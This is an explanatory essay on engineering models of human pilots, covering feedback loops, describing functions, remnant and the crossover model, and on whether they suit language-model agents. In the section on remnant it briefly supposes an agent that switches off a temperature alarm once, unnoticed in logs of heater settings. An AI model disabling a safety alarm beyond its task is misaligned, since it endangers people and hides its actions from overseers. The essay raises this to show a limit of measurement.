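# What models of human pilots and operators teach about modelling AI agents as controllers

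## Feedback loops and the idea of treating an operator as a component

Manual control theory is the branch of engineering that uses the same kind of equations to describe machines and the people who steer them. It took shape during the Second World War, when engineers needed to know how a gunner and a power-driven gun would behave together, and later work centred on aircraft pilots. In *Manual Control Cybernetics*, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) describe the field's aim as using mathematical models to understand and describe how humans control vehicles and devices. These models treat the person as an operator, someone who turns observations into control actions.

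AI agents that run on language models now work in a loop similar to a human operator's. They take in a measurement or a test result, act, and take in the next one. It is still unclear whether equations like those used to model pilots would be useful for understanding such agents.

### The loop

*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) starts with the simplest laboratory version of piloting. An operator watches a dot that keeps drifting away from a fixed mark on a screen, and moves a stick to bring it back. The distance between the dot and the mark is the error. The stick drives the controlled element (written Yc), which might be a simulated aircraft. The controlled element produces an output, such as the aircraft's bank angle. An outside signal, called the forcing function, sets what the output should be from moment to moment. The forcing function minus the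 output is the new error, which moves the dot.

The path runs from the forcing function to the error, then to the operator, the controlled element and the output, and from the output back to the error. In other tasks the forcing function is something to counteract, like a gust of wind, but the path has the same shape.

The return path makes this a feedback loop, or closed loop. Laurent Lessard's course notes *Introduction* illustrate the benefit with a shower. Under open-loop control, a person who knows the right knob setting turns to it and waits, which works until winter chills the cold supply or somebody flushes a toilet. With a hand kept in the water, the person can correct for both disturbances without knowing what caused them.

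### Linearity, time-invariance and the transfer function

Engineers would like every component in a loop to be linear and time-invariant so that they can calculate what the loop will do. *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller* (Gaines, 1969) defines linearity by superposition, meaning that the response to the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the responses to each input alone. Doubling the input therefore doubles the output. Scaling, integrating, differentiating and delaying a signal are all linear operations. An on-off thermostat is not linear, because it turns on the same heat whether the room is one degree too cold or two. A component is time-invariant if the same input produces the same output whenever it is applied. A driver who is getting tired doesn't meet this condition, because their response to the same input changes over time.

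If the input to a stable component with both properties is a sine wave, the output is a sine wave of the same frequency once the start-up effects have died away. It may be taller or shorter than the input and shifted in time. The output's height divided by the input's is the gain at that frequency, and the shift, as a fraction of a cycle, is the phase. In Lessard's example in *Frequency response*, the input is cos(2t) and the output is 0.7·cos(2t − π/3), so the gain is 0.7 and the output lags by 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle.

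The transfer function is the rule that gives gain and phase at every frequency. It fully describes how the component responds, because any ordinary signal is a sum of sine waves, and superposition lets an engineer work out the response to each wave separately and add the results. One of the simplest transfer functions is 1/(s + 1). Replacing s with jω, where ω is the frequency in radians per second and j is the square root of −1, gives a gain of 1/√(1 + ω²) and a lag equal to the arctangent of ω. A slow wave at ω = 0.1 passes almost unchanged, with a gain of 0.995 and a lag of 6 degrees. A fast one at ω = 10 shrinks to a tenth of its height and lags by 84 degrees. A heated room behaves in much the same way on a scale of hours, as its temperature follows slow changes in the heating but barely responds to quick ones.

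Linear models appealed to engineers partly because, as Gaines puts it, the properties of linear systems are almost completely known. Any difficulty therefore lies in how well the model fits the operator, not in solving it.

### Delay, crossover frequency and phase margin

A pure delay shifts a wave by a fixed time without changing its height. That time is a larger share of a fast wave's cycle than of a slow one's. A one-second delay shifts a wave that repeats every minute by 6 degrees, and one that repeats every four seconds by 90 degrees.

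This can make a feedback loop unstable. The correction is supposed to oppose the error, but if the components together delay a wave by half a cycle, the correction arrives just as the error has reversed, and adds to it. The result depends on the gain around the whole loop at that frequency. If the gain is below one, the swing shrinks on each trip round the loop and dies out. In the ordinary case, where the gain falls steadily as frequency rises, a gain above one makes the swing grow.

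Two numbers measure how close a loop is to that condition. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the gain around the loop falls to one, and it is roughly the fastest change the loop can correct. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop could have at that frequency before the total reached half a cycle, or 180 degrees. In *Stability margins*, Lessard works through a loop that crosses over at about 0.8 radians per second with a lag of about 135 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of about 45 degrees.

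The shower shows where the lag comes from. Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, models a person who adjusts the taps while the water takes d seconds to travel through the pipes:

dT/dt = −k · T(t − d)

Here T is the temperature at the showerhead minus the temperature the person wants. The temperature changes at a rate proportional to the person's discomfort d seconds earlier, in the direction that would have relieved it then. The constant k is how strongly the person reacts. Budd finds that how the temperature behaves depends on the product kd. When kd is below 1/e (about 0.37), the temperature settles smoothly. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), it swings between hot and cold but eventually settles. Above π/2, the swings grow.

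The same result follows from gain and phase. The reaction works on the rate of change, so the loop contains an integration, which divides the height of a wave by its frequency ω and costs a quarter of a cycle. The gain around the loop is then k/ω, which equals one when ω = k. So k is the crossover frequency. The lag there is π/2 radians for the integration plus kd for the pipes, and half a cycle is π radians, which leaves a phase margin of π/2 − kd. With a delay of five seconds, the three cases that Budd plots come out like this:

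| Reaction k (per second) | kd | Phase margin | Water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 76° | settles smoothly |
| 0.2 | 1 | 33° | swings, then settles |
| 0.4 | 2 | −25° | swings grow |

At the stability boundary, each full swing lasts four times the delay, which is twenty seconds here. A person can stop the swings by reacting more gently or shortening the pipe, but not by trying harder. A University of Cambridge laboratory exercise uses a shower heater to show students that more gain improves control up to a point and that late measurements can make the loop unstable.

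McRuer and Krendel's crossover model, which describes how pilots adjust to what they fly, gives the same formula for a pilot and an aircraft. The pilot's effective delay, a single time lag for seeing, deciding and moving, replaces the delay in the pipes.

### Why engineers wanted the pilot in these terms

Phase margin is a property of the whole loop, which in an aircraft includes the pilot, so a designer who knows only the aircraft cannot calculate it. The designer O. C. Koppen argued in 1940 that the motion of a controlled airplane combines the characteristics of airplane and pilot, so a satisfactory design needs knowledge of both. Designers mostly worked by trial and error until then and for some time after, and McRuer and Krendel blame this for many of the "adventures and uncertainties" of flight testing.

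In a 1930 report for Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee, W. L. Crowley and Sylvia Skan had already objected that a mathematical study of controlled flight was almost impossible because pilots adapt. Even if an investigator found the law by which a pilot works the controls to get the best out of one machine, the same pilot would follow a different law in another machine, perhaps without noticing. They wrote that the possible laws were "too numerous for a general analysis".

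This argument is stronger than it may look, because it requires only that the component change whenever its surroundings change, not that people be free or mysterious. A measurement made in one machine is then no guide to the next. McRuer and Krendel, who spent their careers on the project that Crowley and Skan thought hopeless, concede that the problem is even harder, since much besides the aircraft affects how a pilot behaves. But they think adaptability was a smaller obstacle than the lack of a feedback theory on which to base any analysis. Engineers had no such theory in 1930, but they did by the early 1940s.

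During the Second World War, Arnold Tustin was an electrical engineer at the British firm Metropolitan-Vickers. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain*, he was describing frequency-based design methods for gun control by 1942. Powered guns then had a human operator, called a layer, who watched the target and turned a handle to keep the gun on it. Tustin recorded the handle's movement and the aiming error while people tracked a simulated moving target, and looked for the relation between the two. He hoped it would be close enough to linear, within the range that mattered in practice, for the existing theory of automatic gun-following to cover manual control as well.

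Strictly, it was not linear. Tustin nonetheless found a nearest linear law that was good enough to be useful. The speed of the handle depended on the error and on how fast the error was changing, after a delay τ:

speed of handle at time t ≈ A · e(t − τ) + B · (rate of change of e at t − τ)

where e is the error and A and B are constants. Tustin matched the delay to the time already known for the passage of nerve signals. The real movements departed from the law in two ways. They were jerky, with the handle moving in bursts, and they varied haphazardly from one moment to the next. Tustin's names for the two parts of such an account have stuck: the best-fitting linear rule is the describing function, and whatever it leaves over is the remnant.

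Tustin used this approximate law to explain some familiar problems in gun-laying and to show that the gun-layer's delay limits accuracy however good the rest of the equipment is. Inspecting the handle traces alone would not have revealed that limit. American engineers working on gun tracking at MIT's Radiation Laboratory and at Aberdeen Proving Ground independently made the same near-linear assumption.

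Tustin tested particular cases and fitted a law to the operator's behaviour in them. The law was narrower than the general analysis that Crowley and Skan had said was out of reach, so it did not refute them, but engineers could use it.

### A language-model agent in the operator's seat

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that continues it. By itself it controls nothing. To make it an agent, developers surround it with a harness, the software that supplies its context, tools, memory and feedback. The harness adds an observation to the model's input, and the model returns text that includes a request, such as to set a heater to 60 per cent or to run a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. The operator in this loop is the model and harness together, so changing how often the harness takes a reading,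 or how much of the history it keeps, changes the operator even if the model stays the same.

Two tasks will show how well the old vocabulary fits. In the first, an agent keeps a room at a chosen temperature by setting the heater every few minutes. In the second, an agent repairs a program until its tests pass.

| Part of the loop | Thermostat task | Coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing function | chosen temperature; weather to counteract | the specification or bug report, and later changes to it |
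| Error | degrees above or below the chosen temperature | failing tests, error messages, a reviewer's complaints |
| Operator | model and harness | model and harness |
| Control action | heater setting | an edit or a command |
| Controlled element | heater and room | the code, with its build and test system |
| Output | room temperature | what the program does when it runs |
| Delay | time between readings plus time to generate a reply | time to generate a reply plus time to run the tests |

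For the thermostat, the match is close. The error is a number of degrees and the action is a percentage, so we can ask whether twice the error brings twice the change in heating. The response stops being linear at the ends of the heater's range, since the heater cannot go below zero or above full power, but engineers are used to that. Time-invariance is more doubtful. The text the model reads usually grows with every turn, so a two-degree error on the fortieth reading may not get the same response as on the third.

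The coding task fits the theory much more loosely. Gain is a ratio of heights, and a bug report has no obvious height. An analyst could compare the number of failing tests with the number of changed lines, but other counts would be just as defensible and would give different gains. Superposition is even harder to apply because it requires adding two inputs. Pasting two bug reports together is not addition in the sense the theory needs, and a single line may fix both. The size of the error also doesn't reliably measure the distance to the goal, since two hundred failing tests can come from one missing bracket and a single failing test can take a week to fix.

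The effect of a delay also depends on whether the controlled system keeps changing while the agent waits. A room goes on cooling while the model generates its reply. McRuer and Krendel note that nearly all of their basic controlled elements keep moving, or stay displaced, after the operator has stopped acting, which is why the operator has to keep working. Code mostly stays as the last edit left it, so taking ten minutes over an edit does not by itself cause growing oscillations. The shower problem comes back if the agent sends a second and third fix while the tests are still running on the first, because it is then correcting an error that its earlier fixes may already have removed.

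Most agents also have a human overseer, who watches the work and can redirect or stop it. The overseer is also an operator, but in a different loop. The overseer observes the agent's conduct and acts through instructions and interruptions, and the controlled element is the agent together with its task. This loop has its own delay and, if the term applies at all, its own phase margin. The pilot studies measured people controlling an aircraft directly. They did not measure language models, and a supervisor reading logs is doing a different task from those pilots, so the findings do not automatically apply to agents or their overseers.

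Some linear rule will fit nearly any record of errors and actions, so a fit alone is little evidence that a model is useful. McRuer and Krendel set a harder standard, which is that a model should also predict the results of experiments that investigators design to push it beyond its original scope. By that standard, we should ask for which AI agents, tasks and purposes a controller description would predict something new.

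In the thermostat example, suppose an engineer measures an agent that gets a reading every minute, fits a gain and a delay, and calculates that the room temperature will start to swing if the readings come every six minutes. The engineer then slows the readings down and watches the temperature. If the swings start at the calculated interval, the description has made a correct prediction. If the agent starts making smaller adjustments because its readings are further apart, the prediction fails for the reason Crowley and Skan gave in 1930.

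## Describing functions and remnant: what a linear model of an adaptive operator claims

Tustin described the gun-layer with a linear rule and a leftover. Engineers who studied pilots kept that division, and McRuer and Krendel call the two parts together a quasi-linear model:

c = Yp · e + n

Here e is the error the operator sees, c is the control action, Yp is the describing function and n is the remnant. The dot means that each sine wave in the error gets Yp's gain and phase at that frequency. Investigators choose Yp so that the remnant has no linear correlation with the forcing function. No other linear rule applied to the same signal could then account for more of the output.

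The equation holds for any operator, even one who ignores the display and moves the stick arbitrarily, because some value of the remnant n always makes the two sides equal. Using the equation as a model adds three claims that can be wrong: that Yp accounts for much of the output, that repeating the experiment gives the same Yp, and that n contains nothing important.

### A rule that belongs to a situation

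A transfer function holds for any input. A describing function belongs to a component together with the conditions of the measurement.

An on-off thermostat shows how a controller's describing function can change while its rule stays the same. The heater runs at full power when the room is too cold and is off otherwise, so its output, measured from the midpoint, is either +50 or −50 percentage points. If the error varies as a sine wave, the output is a square wave. The sine wave that best fits a square wave of amplitude M has amplitude 4M/π, which here is about 64 points. When the error swings by one degree either way, the describing function is therefore a gain of about 64 points per degree. When the error swings by two degrees either way, the heater's output is the same, so the gain is about 32.

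A quasi-linear model of a human operator depends on many conditions besides the size of the input. McRuer and Krendel group these into the task (display, controlled element, forcing function), the environment (vibration, temperature), the procedure (instructions, order of trials) and the operator's own state (training, motivation, fatigue). Strictly, a change in any of these conditions calls for a new quasi-linear model. For a language-model agent, the list would also have to include the model version, the prompt's wording, the settings that control how random the replies are, and how much history the harness supplies.

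### How much of the output the rule accounts for

The usual measure of fit is the linear correlation, ρ²:

ρ² = linearly correlated output power / total output power

Power here means the average square of a signal, and the total is the correlated part plus the remnant. A value of 1 means the linear rule accounts for all the power in the measured frequency band.

A high correlated share of output power may reflect a narrow measurement band rather than a small remnant. Investigators often build the forcing function from a handful of sine waves, so the correlated output sits at exactly those frequencies, while a pilot's remnant spreads across all frequencies. Suppose the correlated output at one frequency has a power of 4 units, and the remnant has 1 unit for every radian per second of bandwidth. In a band one radian per second wide, the correlated share is 4/5, or 0.8. In a band a tenth as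 wide, it is 4/4.1, or 0.98. McRuer and Krendel point out that the share approaches 1 as the band narrows, however large the remnant is. They therefore also compare the remnant's power with the total output power.

For the on-off heater, the fitted sine wave contains 8/π², or 81 per cent, of the output's power. The rest is in harmonics at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of the input frequency, so ρ² is 1 in a narrow band around that frequency. A controller with no graded response can therefore look about four-fifths linear when measured by total output power, and perfectly linear when measured by ρ² in that band. Its remnant consists of those harmonics and contains no randomness.

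### Five assumptions, and whether an agent could meet them

In the last chapter of their report, McRuer and Krendel list five assumptions behind applications of the model. Pilots in tracking experiments meet these assumptions fairly well, but language-model agents would meet some easily and others hardly at all.

The model requires a forcing function that looks random and is stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same over time. An experimenter could give the thermostat agent such an input by varying the target temperature as a sum of several sine waves. It is harder to ensure that the input looks random to an agent than to a pilot, because earlier readings stay in the agent's context and an agent with a code tool could fit the waves and predict the next value. A coding agent receives no such input in its ordinary work.

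The operator's average behaviour also has to be statistically stable. A language model is more stable than a pilot in one respect, since its weights normally stay fixed during a task and it does not get tired. But the record it reads keeps growing. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *When control meets large language models* that agents have to maintain state across steps while they interact with changing environments. A harness that showed the agent only the last ten readings would make its behaviour more stable, but the resulting describing function would apply only to an agent with that short memory.

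The controlled element must also respond in the same way throughout. McRuer and Krendel think this holds in the overwhelming majority of flying outside emergencies, and it holds for a room as long as nobody opens a window. Code does not meet this condition, because each edit the agent makes changes the program and so changes what the next edit will do. This problem has no close parallel in flying.

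Only measurement can show whether the linear part covers a usefully large share of the operator's behaviour. A large share seems plausible for an agent that sets a heater by a percentage. For the coding agent, there is still no agreed way to count errors and actions.

The last assumption is that the remnant, when an analyst treats it as noise from the operator, "does not 'hide' more fundamental phenomena" that matter to the whole system. I expect this assumption to cause the most trouble with agents, and the critics of pilot models also challenged it.

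### What the remnant might contain

According to McRuer and Krendel, early critics objected to having a remnant at all because they felt that forcing a pilot onto a "Procrustean bed of linearity" cut off the interesting and distinctively human part of the behaviour. A stronger objection was that better nonlinear models would explain much of the supposed noise as lawful behaviour. This can happen, as with the on-off heater, where a nonlinear rule accounts for the entire remnant.

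For many years the charge had no direct answer. The answer that eventually came relies on the fact that different causes leave different traces when the forcing function is a sum of a few sine waves:

| Possible cause of the remnant | Trace in the output |
|---|---|
| A fixed nonlinear rule | sharp peaks at new frequencies; a describing function that changes with the size of the input |
| Sampling the error at regular intervals | sharp peaks at fixed distances from the input frequencies |
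| Random changes in the operator's gain or delay | a smooth spread over frequencies, which grows with the error |
| Noise that has nothing to do with the error | typically a smooth spread, which stays the same when the error grows |

Pilots' remnant was smooth, without the sharp peaks, and their describing functions hardly changed with the size of the forcing function over a wide range. Remnant measurements from different experiments agreed best when analysts expressed them as noise at the operator's input and divided them by the variance of the error, so the remnant grows with the error. McRuer and Krendel conclude that in single-loop tasks, where the pilot controls one quantity from one display, the remnant is mostly random variation in the pilot's own parameters. In their model, the pilot's gain is K + ΔK(t) and the delay is τ + Δτ(t), where ΔK and Δτ vary randomly. They admit that how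 to divide the variation between gain and delay is partly a matter of choice.

This is good evidence against a fixed nonlinear rule or a regular clock inside the pilot. It is weaker evidence against irregular timing, because an operator who samples at uneven intervals can also produce a smooth spread. In *Visuo‐manual tracking*, Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues (2017) ask whether intermittent control can account for the remnant without sensorimotor noise.

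McRuer and Krendel also report exceptions. When the task requires pilots to anticipate strongly, their stick movements become more like pulses. In many ordinary flying tasks, pilots leave the controls alone until the aircraft has strayed far enough to bother them, and a model of separate adjustments may describe this behaviour better. A small remnant also persists without a forcing function.

An experimenter can separate the random and systematic parts of an agent's remnant by repeating a single moment of a run. The harness can save the exact text that the model received at, say, the fortieth reading and run the model on it a hundred times. The scatter among the replies is random variation. If the average reply still departs from the linear rule, that departure is systematic, and a better model of the agent could account for it. Researchers could not return a pilot to the same moment, so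 they had to work from spectra.

A small, mostly random remnant could still contain something important, because power measures how large a signal is, not how much it matters. If an agent makes a thousand sensible heater adjustments and switches off the temperature alarm once, the alarm command adds almost nothing to the remnant. If the analyst logs only heater settings, the command may not appear in the record at all.

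McRuer and Krendel also say that meaningful measurements need at least 5 to 10 seconds, and that a describing function with constant parameters cannot adequately describe what a pilot does over shorter periods. It describes an average over many small corrections, not how a pilot reacts to a jolt in a particular half-second. A describing function for an agent that acts once a minute would also be an average, though the limit would no longer be 5 to 10 seconds. It would need a record of many actions and would be a poor guide to any single one.

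### Sine waves in arithmetic questions

*MathBode* (Wang, 2025) applies gain and phase to language models. The benchmark varies one number in a maths problem as a sine wave over 64 questions, then fits one sine wave to the model's answers and another to the correct answers. Gain and phase compare the model's wave with the correct one, so a perfect solver has a gain of 1 and a phase of zero.

There are five families of problem: a linear equation, a ratio that levels off, compound interest, a pair of simultaneous equations and the scaling of similar triangles. The wave goes through 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 cycles in the 64 questions. Wang tested five models, all well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and ranked them on the results at four and eight cycles:

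| Model | Overall score (1 is best) | Gain error, linear equation | Gain error, compound interest | Phase error, simultaneous equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.834 | 0.002 | 0.051 | 26.4° |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.782 | 0.009 | 0.323 | 2.6° |
| GPT-4o | 0.778 | 0.003 | 6.819 | 7.4° |
| Llama 4 | 0.644 | 0.312 | 6.512 | 4.5° |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.360 | 0.313 | 8.418 | 42.4° |

The gain error is the average distance of the gain from 1. Since a gain cannot be negative, an average of 6.8 means that at least some of GPT-4o's fitted waves were nearly eight times the correct height.

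Wang describes most of the models as "low-pass", with a gain that falls and a lag that grows as the wave gets faster. In a pilot, that pattern would mean that the operator cannot keep up. It cannot mean that here, because a faster wave does not make the questions arrive any faster. The full text of the questions is on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. Each question stands alone, with no earlier questions or answers included. One, for example, is a request for the compound interest on $100 at 8.068281613 per cent for six years. The model's reply also has no effect on the next question, so there is no feedback loop.

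The "frequency" is therefore only a way of choosing which questions to ask. The question about 8.068281613 per cent has the same wording whether it comes third in a one-cycle sweep or second in a two-cycle sweep. In sweeps that start at the middle of the wave, a one-cycle sweep uses 33 different interest rates, while a sixteen-cycle sweep repeats only three (the middle, the highest and the lowest). If the fitted gain differs between these two sweeps, the cause is the choice of rates or some variation between repeats.

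The phase has the same problem. An operator who lags responds differently to the same input on the way up and on the way down. In the one-cycle sweep, the questions just before and just after the peak both use 8.348314654 per cent, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same question must give the same answer to both. Its answers are then symmetrical about the peak, and the fitted phase can only be zero or, if the wave comes out upside down, 180 degrees. Values in between can come from averaging such sweeps, from uneven mistakes in sweeps that start elsewhere on the wave, or from a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions. Wang suggests that large phase errors could destabilise procedures that feed answers back in. Wrong answers might well destabilise them, but these data contain no delay that would have that effect.

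The benchmark measures local slope, meaning whether an answer changes by the right amount when a number in the question changes slightly. On the linear equation, DeepSeek V3.1 came within 0.2 per cent on average. This is a kind of local linearity, but it comes from the problem, since the correct answer is nearly a straight line over a small range and any accurate solver will reproduce it. Wang says that the method does not assume a linear, time-invariant model, and warns in an appendix against claiming linearity from single sine waves alone.

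### A population that switched

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested whether a group of agents responds smoothly to incentives. Qian preregistered the predictions and the rules for judging them. In each run, 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly chose a position from 0 to 15. A reward rose steadily from nothing at position 0 to a peak of 12g at position 12. A separate bonus, γ, was available only at position 0, where the experimenter wanted the agents to go. Agents also earned a small amount for standing together.

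The theory under test predicted that the group's average distance from position 0 would vary smoothly, in proportion to g/γ and to how widely the agents were spread out. Qian ran three values of g against three of γ, eight times each, for 72 runs. Here are the nine conditions in order of the ratio between the bonus and the peak reward:

| Bonus γ | Peak reward 12g | γ/12g | Average distance from target | Spread between runs |
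|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 0.08 | 12.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.24 | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 10.2 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 0.71 | 10.6 | 4.5 |
| 18 | 24 | 0.75 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 18 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 18 | 3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the bonus exceeded the peak reward, every agent went to the target in every run. Otherwise, most groups gathered at or near the peak. The theory applies only if the agents stay spread out. They never stayed spread out enough to meet the preregistered threshold, so the formal verdict was that the experiment could not answer the question. Qian found the step in the results, and the preregistered predictions did not include it.

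Much of that step probably comes from the task. The agents could see the payoffs, and a perfectly rational person seeking the larger payoff would produce the same step, choosing position 12 when 12g is larger and position 0 when γ is larger. The grid also has no condition between ratios of 0.75 and 2, so we can't tell how abruptly the behaviour changed within that gap.

Qian concludes that interventions on such a population either switch it to another state or do nothing, and supports this with an exploratory comparison. Starting from γ = 6 and g = 0.7, raising γ by 0.5 did not help, while lowering g by 0.5 sent all eight groups to the target. The changes were equal in absolute terms, but the first raised γ by 8 per cent and moved the ratio from 0.71 to 0.77, while the second cut g by 71 per cent and moved the ratio to 2.5.

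The runs just below the switch are harder for a linear model to describe. Eight groups ran under identical conditions, with γ = 6 and g = 0.7. Seven finished at average distances between 10 and 14.6, and one finished at 0.3. An analyst who averaged many such runs at closely spaced ratios might well find a gentle slope and fit a line to it, but the slope would measure how often groups switched, not how far any one group moved. Away from the switch, a linear description is accurate but almost uninformative, because a small change in either incentive has almost no effect.

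The two experiments suggest that the form of the answer matters, though neither measured a describing function in McRuer and Krendel's sense, because neither had an agent correcting an error that changed over time. Wang asked for numbers, which can change by small amounts, and Qian asked for a choice between places with two competing peaks. A harness can impose either form on the same thermostat agent. If the agent can set any heater power from 0 to 100 per cent, its response may be graded enough for a gain to be meaningful. If the only commands are "on" and "off", its output is a square wave whatever the model computes, and a linear fit could still account for about four-fifths of it.

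## How operators adapt to what they control: the crossover model

Crowley and Skan were right that a pilot follows different laws in different aircraft, but the laws are related. The product of the pilot's describing function Yp and the controlled element's transfer function Yc is nearly the same from one machine to another, at least around the crossover frequency. McRuer and Krendel call this relation, the crossover model, the only idea in their subject with "any pretensions to general applicability".

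### One pilot, several machines

In a transfer function, dividing by s means integrating a signal and multiplying by s means taking its rate of change. So the stick sets the output's position when Yc = K, its speed when Yc = K/s, and its acceleration when Yc = K/s². Steering a car at moderate speed is roughly K/s, because holding the wheel at a fixed angle makes the heading change at a steady rate. A spacecraft with its damper off is K/s², because a push starts it turning and it keeps turning until an opposite push stops it.

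McRuer and Krendel recorded a professional instructor pilot with long practice at these tasks as he did the dot-tracking task with a random-looking forcing function and a stiff stick held between thumb and forefinger. They slid the trace of his stick along the trace of the error, or of some simple function of the error, until the two overlapped, to find his rule for each controlled element.

With K/s, the stick trace was a scaled copy of the error, delayed by 0.14 seconds, apart from a few tiny wiggles. With K/s², the integral of the stick movement matched the error after a delay of 0.43 seconds, so the pilot was responding to how fast the error was changing, although the stick and error traces themselves looked almost unrelated. The record for K comes from a different operator, "a relatively untrained non-pilot", whose stick movement followed the integral of the error.

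| Controlled element | What happens if the operator holds the stick over | What the stick movement followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | output moves to a new position and stays | integral of the error | 0.18 s (other subject) |
| K/s | output moves at a steady speed | the error | 0.14 s |
| K/[s(s/3 + 1)] | output builds up to a steady speed | the error plus its rate of change | 0.16 s |
| K/s² | output keeps accelerating | rate of change of the error | 0.43 s |
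| K/(s − 2) | output runs away | the error | 0.07 s |
| K/[(s + 3)(s − 1.5)] | output runs away after a lag | the error plus its rate of change | 0.20 s |

Responding to the rate of change, which engineers call generating lead, takes time. The pilot's delay tripled between K/s and K/s². His record for K/s² also contains an almost regular swing that was not in the forcing function, a sign of a small phase margin. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Manual Control II*, pilots like gain, dislike having to generate lead, and rate machines of second and higher order poorly. The pilot's delay was shortest with K/(s − 2), where an uncorrected error doubles about every third of a second.

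### The product that stays the same

Write τ for the delay and e^(−τs) for its transfer function. The three simplest cases then multiply out as follows, with the operator in the first bracket and the controlled element in the second:

(Kp · e^(−τs) / s) · (K)

(Kp · e^(−τs)) · (K / s)

(Kp · s · e^(−τs)) · (K / s²)

All three come to K · Kp · e^(−τs) / s. The operator integrates when the machine doesn't, and undoes one integration when the machine has one too many. With K/[s(s/3 + 1)], the pilot supplied a factor of about (s + 3), which cancels the machine's lag. For the two runaway elements the product has s − 2 or s − 1.5 at the bottom instead of s, and at frequencies well above 2 radians per second that makes little difference. So, near crossover:

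Yp · Yc ≈ ωc · e^(−τs) / s

Only two numbers remain, the crossover frequency ωc and the effective delay τ. This is the shower loop again, with ωc in place of the person's reaction k and the pilot's delay in place of the pipes', so

phase margin = π/2 − τωc

and the loop becomes unstable when τωc reaches π/2.

McRuer and Krendel also give values fitted to measurements from a 1965 experiment that covered a range of frequencies. These delays differ from those in the first table, which came from one pilot's traces and, they admit, from judging the overlap by eye.

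| Controlled element | Crossover frequency ωc | Delay τ | Phase margin | Highest stable ωc at that delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K/s | 4.75 rad/s | 0.18 s | 41° | 8.7 rad/s |
| K/s² | 3.25 rad/s | 0.33 s | 29° | 4.8 rad/s |

The K/s² loop is slower and closer to oscillating. Pilots had to slow down because, with a delay of 0.33 seconds, a loop that crossed over at 4.75 radians per second, as the K/s loop did, would have had almost no phase margin left (last column).

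### The right law in the wrong machine

Suppose the K/s pilot moves to K/s² and still corrects in proportion to the error, 0.18 seconds late. The product of the pilot's and the vehicle's transfer functions is now K · Kp · e^(−0.18s) / s². The two integrations add 180 degrees of lag at every frequency, which leaves no phase margin even without the delay. With the delay, the phase margin is −τωc, which is negative at any gain.

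If someone pushes a puck on frictionless ice towards a mark with a force proportional to its distance from the mark, the force acts like a spring and the puck swings back and forth for ever. If the pushes come late, the person is still pushing the puck forwards for a moment after it has passed the mark, which adds energy to each swing. At a gain that makes the loop cross over at 1 radian per second, the swings double in size about every 8 seconds. Lowering the gain slows this growth but does not make the loop stable.

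A pilot could also make the opposite mistake and respond only to the error's rate of change, which suits K/s², when controlling a K/s machine. The loop would then have the same gain at all frequencies. That gain would have to stay below one for stability, so more than half of any fixed offset would remain.

Crowley and Skan therefore understated the problem in one way. A law measured in one machine may be impossible in the next, not just inaccurate, because any pilot who kept to it would lose control. But the need to stay in control also rules out most of the laws they thought too numerous to analyse.

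### From a description to a prediction

Because the product YpYc stays the same, an engineer can predict the pilot's control law for a machine that nobody has flown. Dividing ωc · e^(−τs)/s by the new machine's Yc gives the expected Yp near crossover. The engineer still needs values for ωc and τ, and McRuer and Krendel give rules for both.

The delay depends mainly on how much lead the machine requires. It shrinks by about 0.08 seconds for every radian per second of forcing function bandwidth, mostly because the pilot's muscles tense when the task speeds up. The delay is therefore longest with a very slow forcing function, and the crossover frequency is roughly the one that would put the loop on the edge of instability with that longest delay. The forcing function in the 1965 experiment had a bandwidth of 2.5 radians per second, so the longest delays are 0.2 seconds above the measured ones,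 which makes them 0.38 seconds for K/s and 0.53 seconds for K/s². Dividing π/2 by these delays gives crossover frequencies of 4.1 and 3.0 radians per second. The measured values were 15 and 10 per cent higher, which is consistent with the slight rise with bandwidth that the rules allow for.

A practised pilot also compensates for changes in the machine's gain. If an engineer makes the controlled element twice as sensitive, the pilot halves his own gain and the crossover frequency stays the same. With a fixed controller, the crossover frequency would double. In the K/s loop above, it would reach 9.5 radians per second, which is past the stability limit.

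### How large the error will be

The crossover model also predicts how well the pilot will track. If the forcing function has equal power at all frequencies up to ωi and none above, McRuer and Krendel arrive at what they call the "1/3 law":

mean-square error / mean-square forcing function ≈ (1/3) · (ωi/ωc)²

For K/s, with ωi = 2.5 and ωc = 4.75, the ratio is (1/3) · 0.277, or about 0.09. The square root is 0.30, so the typical error is about 30 per cent of the typical size of the signal. The law omits the delay, on the assumption that ωi · τ is small. Integrating the full expression, including the delay, gives 0.10, close to the law's 0.09. For K/s², the law is much less accurate, giving 0.20 where the full integral gives 0.31. Neither the law nor the full integral includes any error caused by the remnant.

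According to the law, doubling the crossover frequency cuts the mean-square error to a quarter. But it also reduces the phase margin, and a pilot can't avoid this trade-off. If the forcing function is fast enough, the advantage disappears, because a loop amplifies errors near its crossover frequency. Pilots respond by lowering their gain. According to McRuer and Krendel, they do this when the forcing function's bandwidth reaches about 0.8 times the basic crossover frequency.

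### Where the model fails

McRuer and Krendel say the crossover model is neither appropriate nor accurate far from crossover. At low frequencies, pilots lag more than it predicts. The correction they fit for K/s² adds 0.33/ω radians of lag, which is 38 degrees at 0.5 radians per second. It is still 6 degrees at crossover, so the 29-degree margin in the table is closer to 23. At high frequencies, the dynamics of muscle and stick dominate. These errors usually have little effect on predictions about the whole loop, because the output follows the input almost regardless of the details where the gain is very high, and feedback has little effect where the gain is very low.

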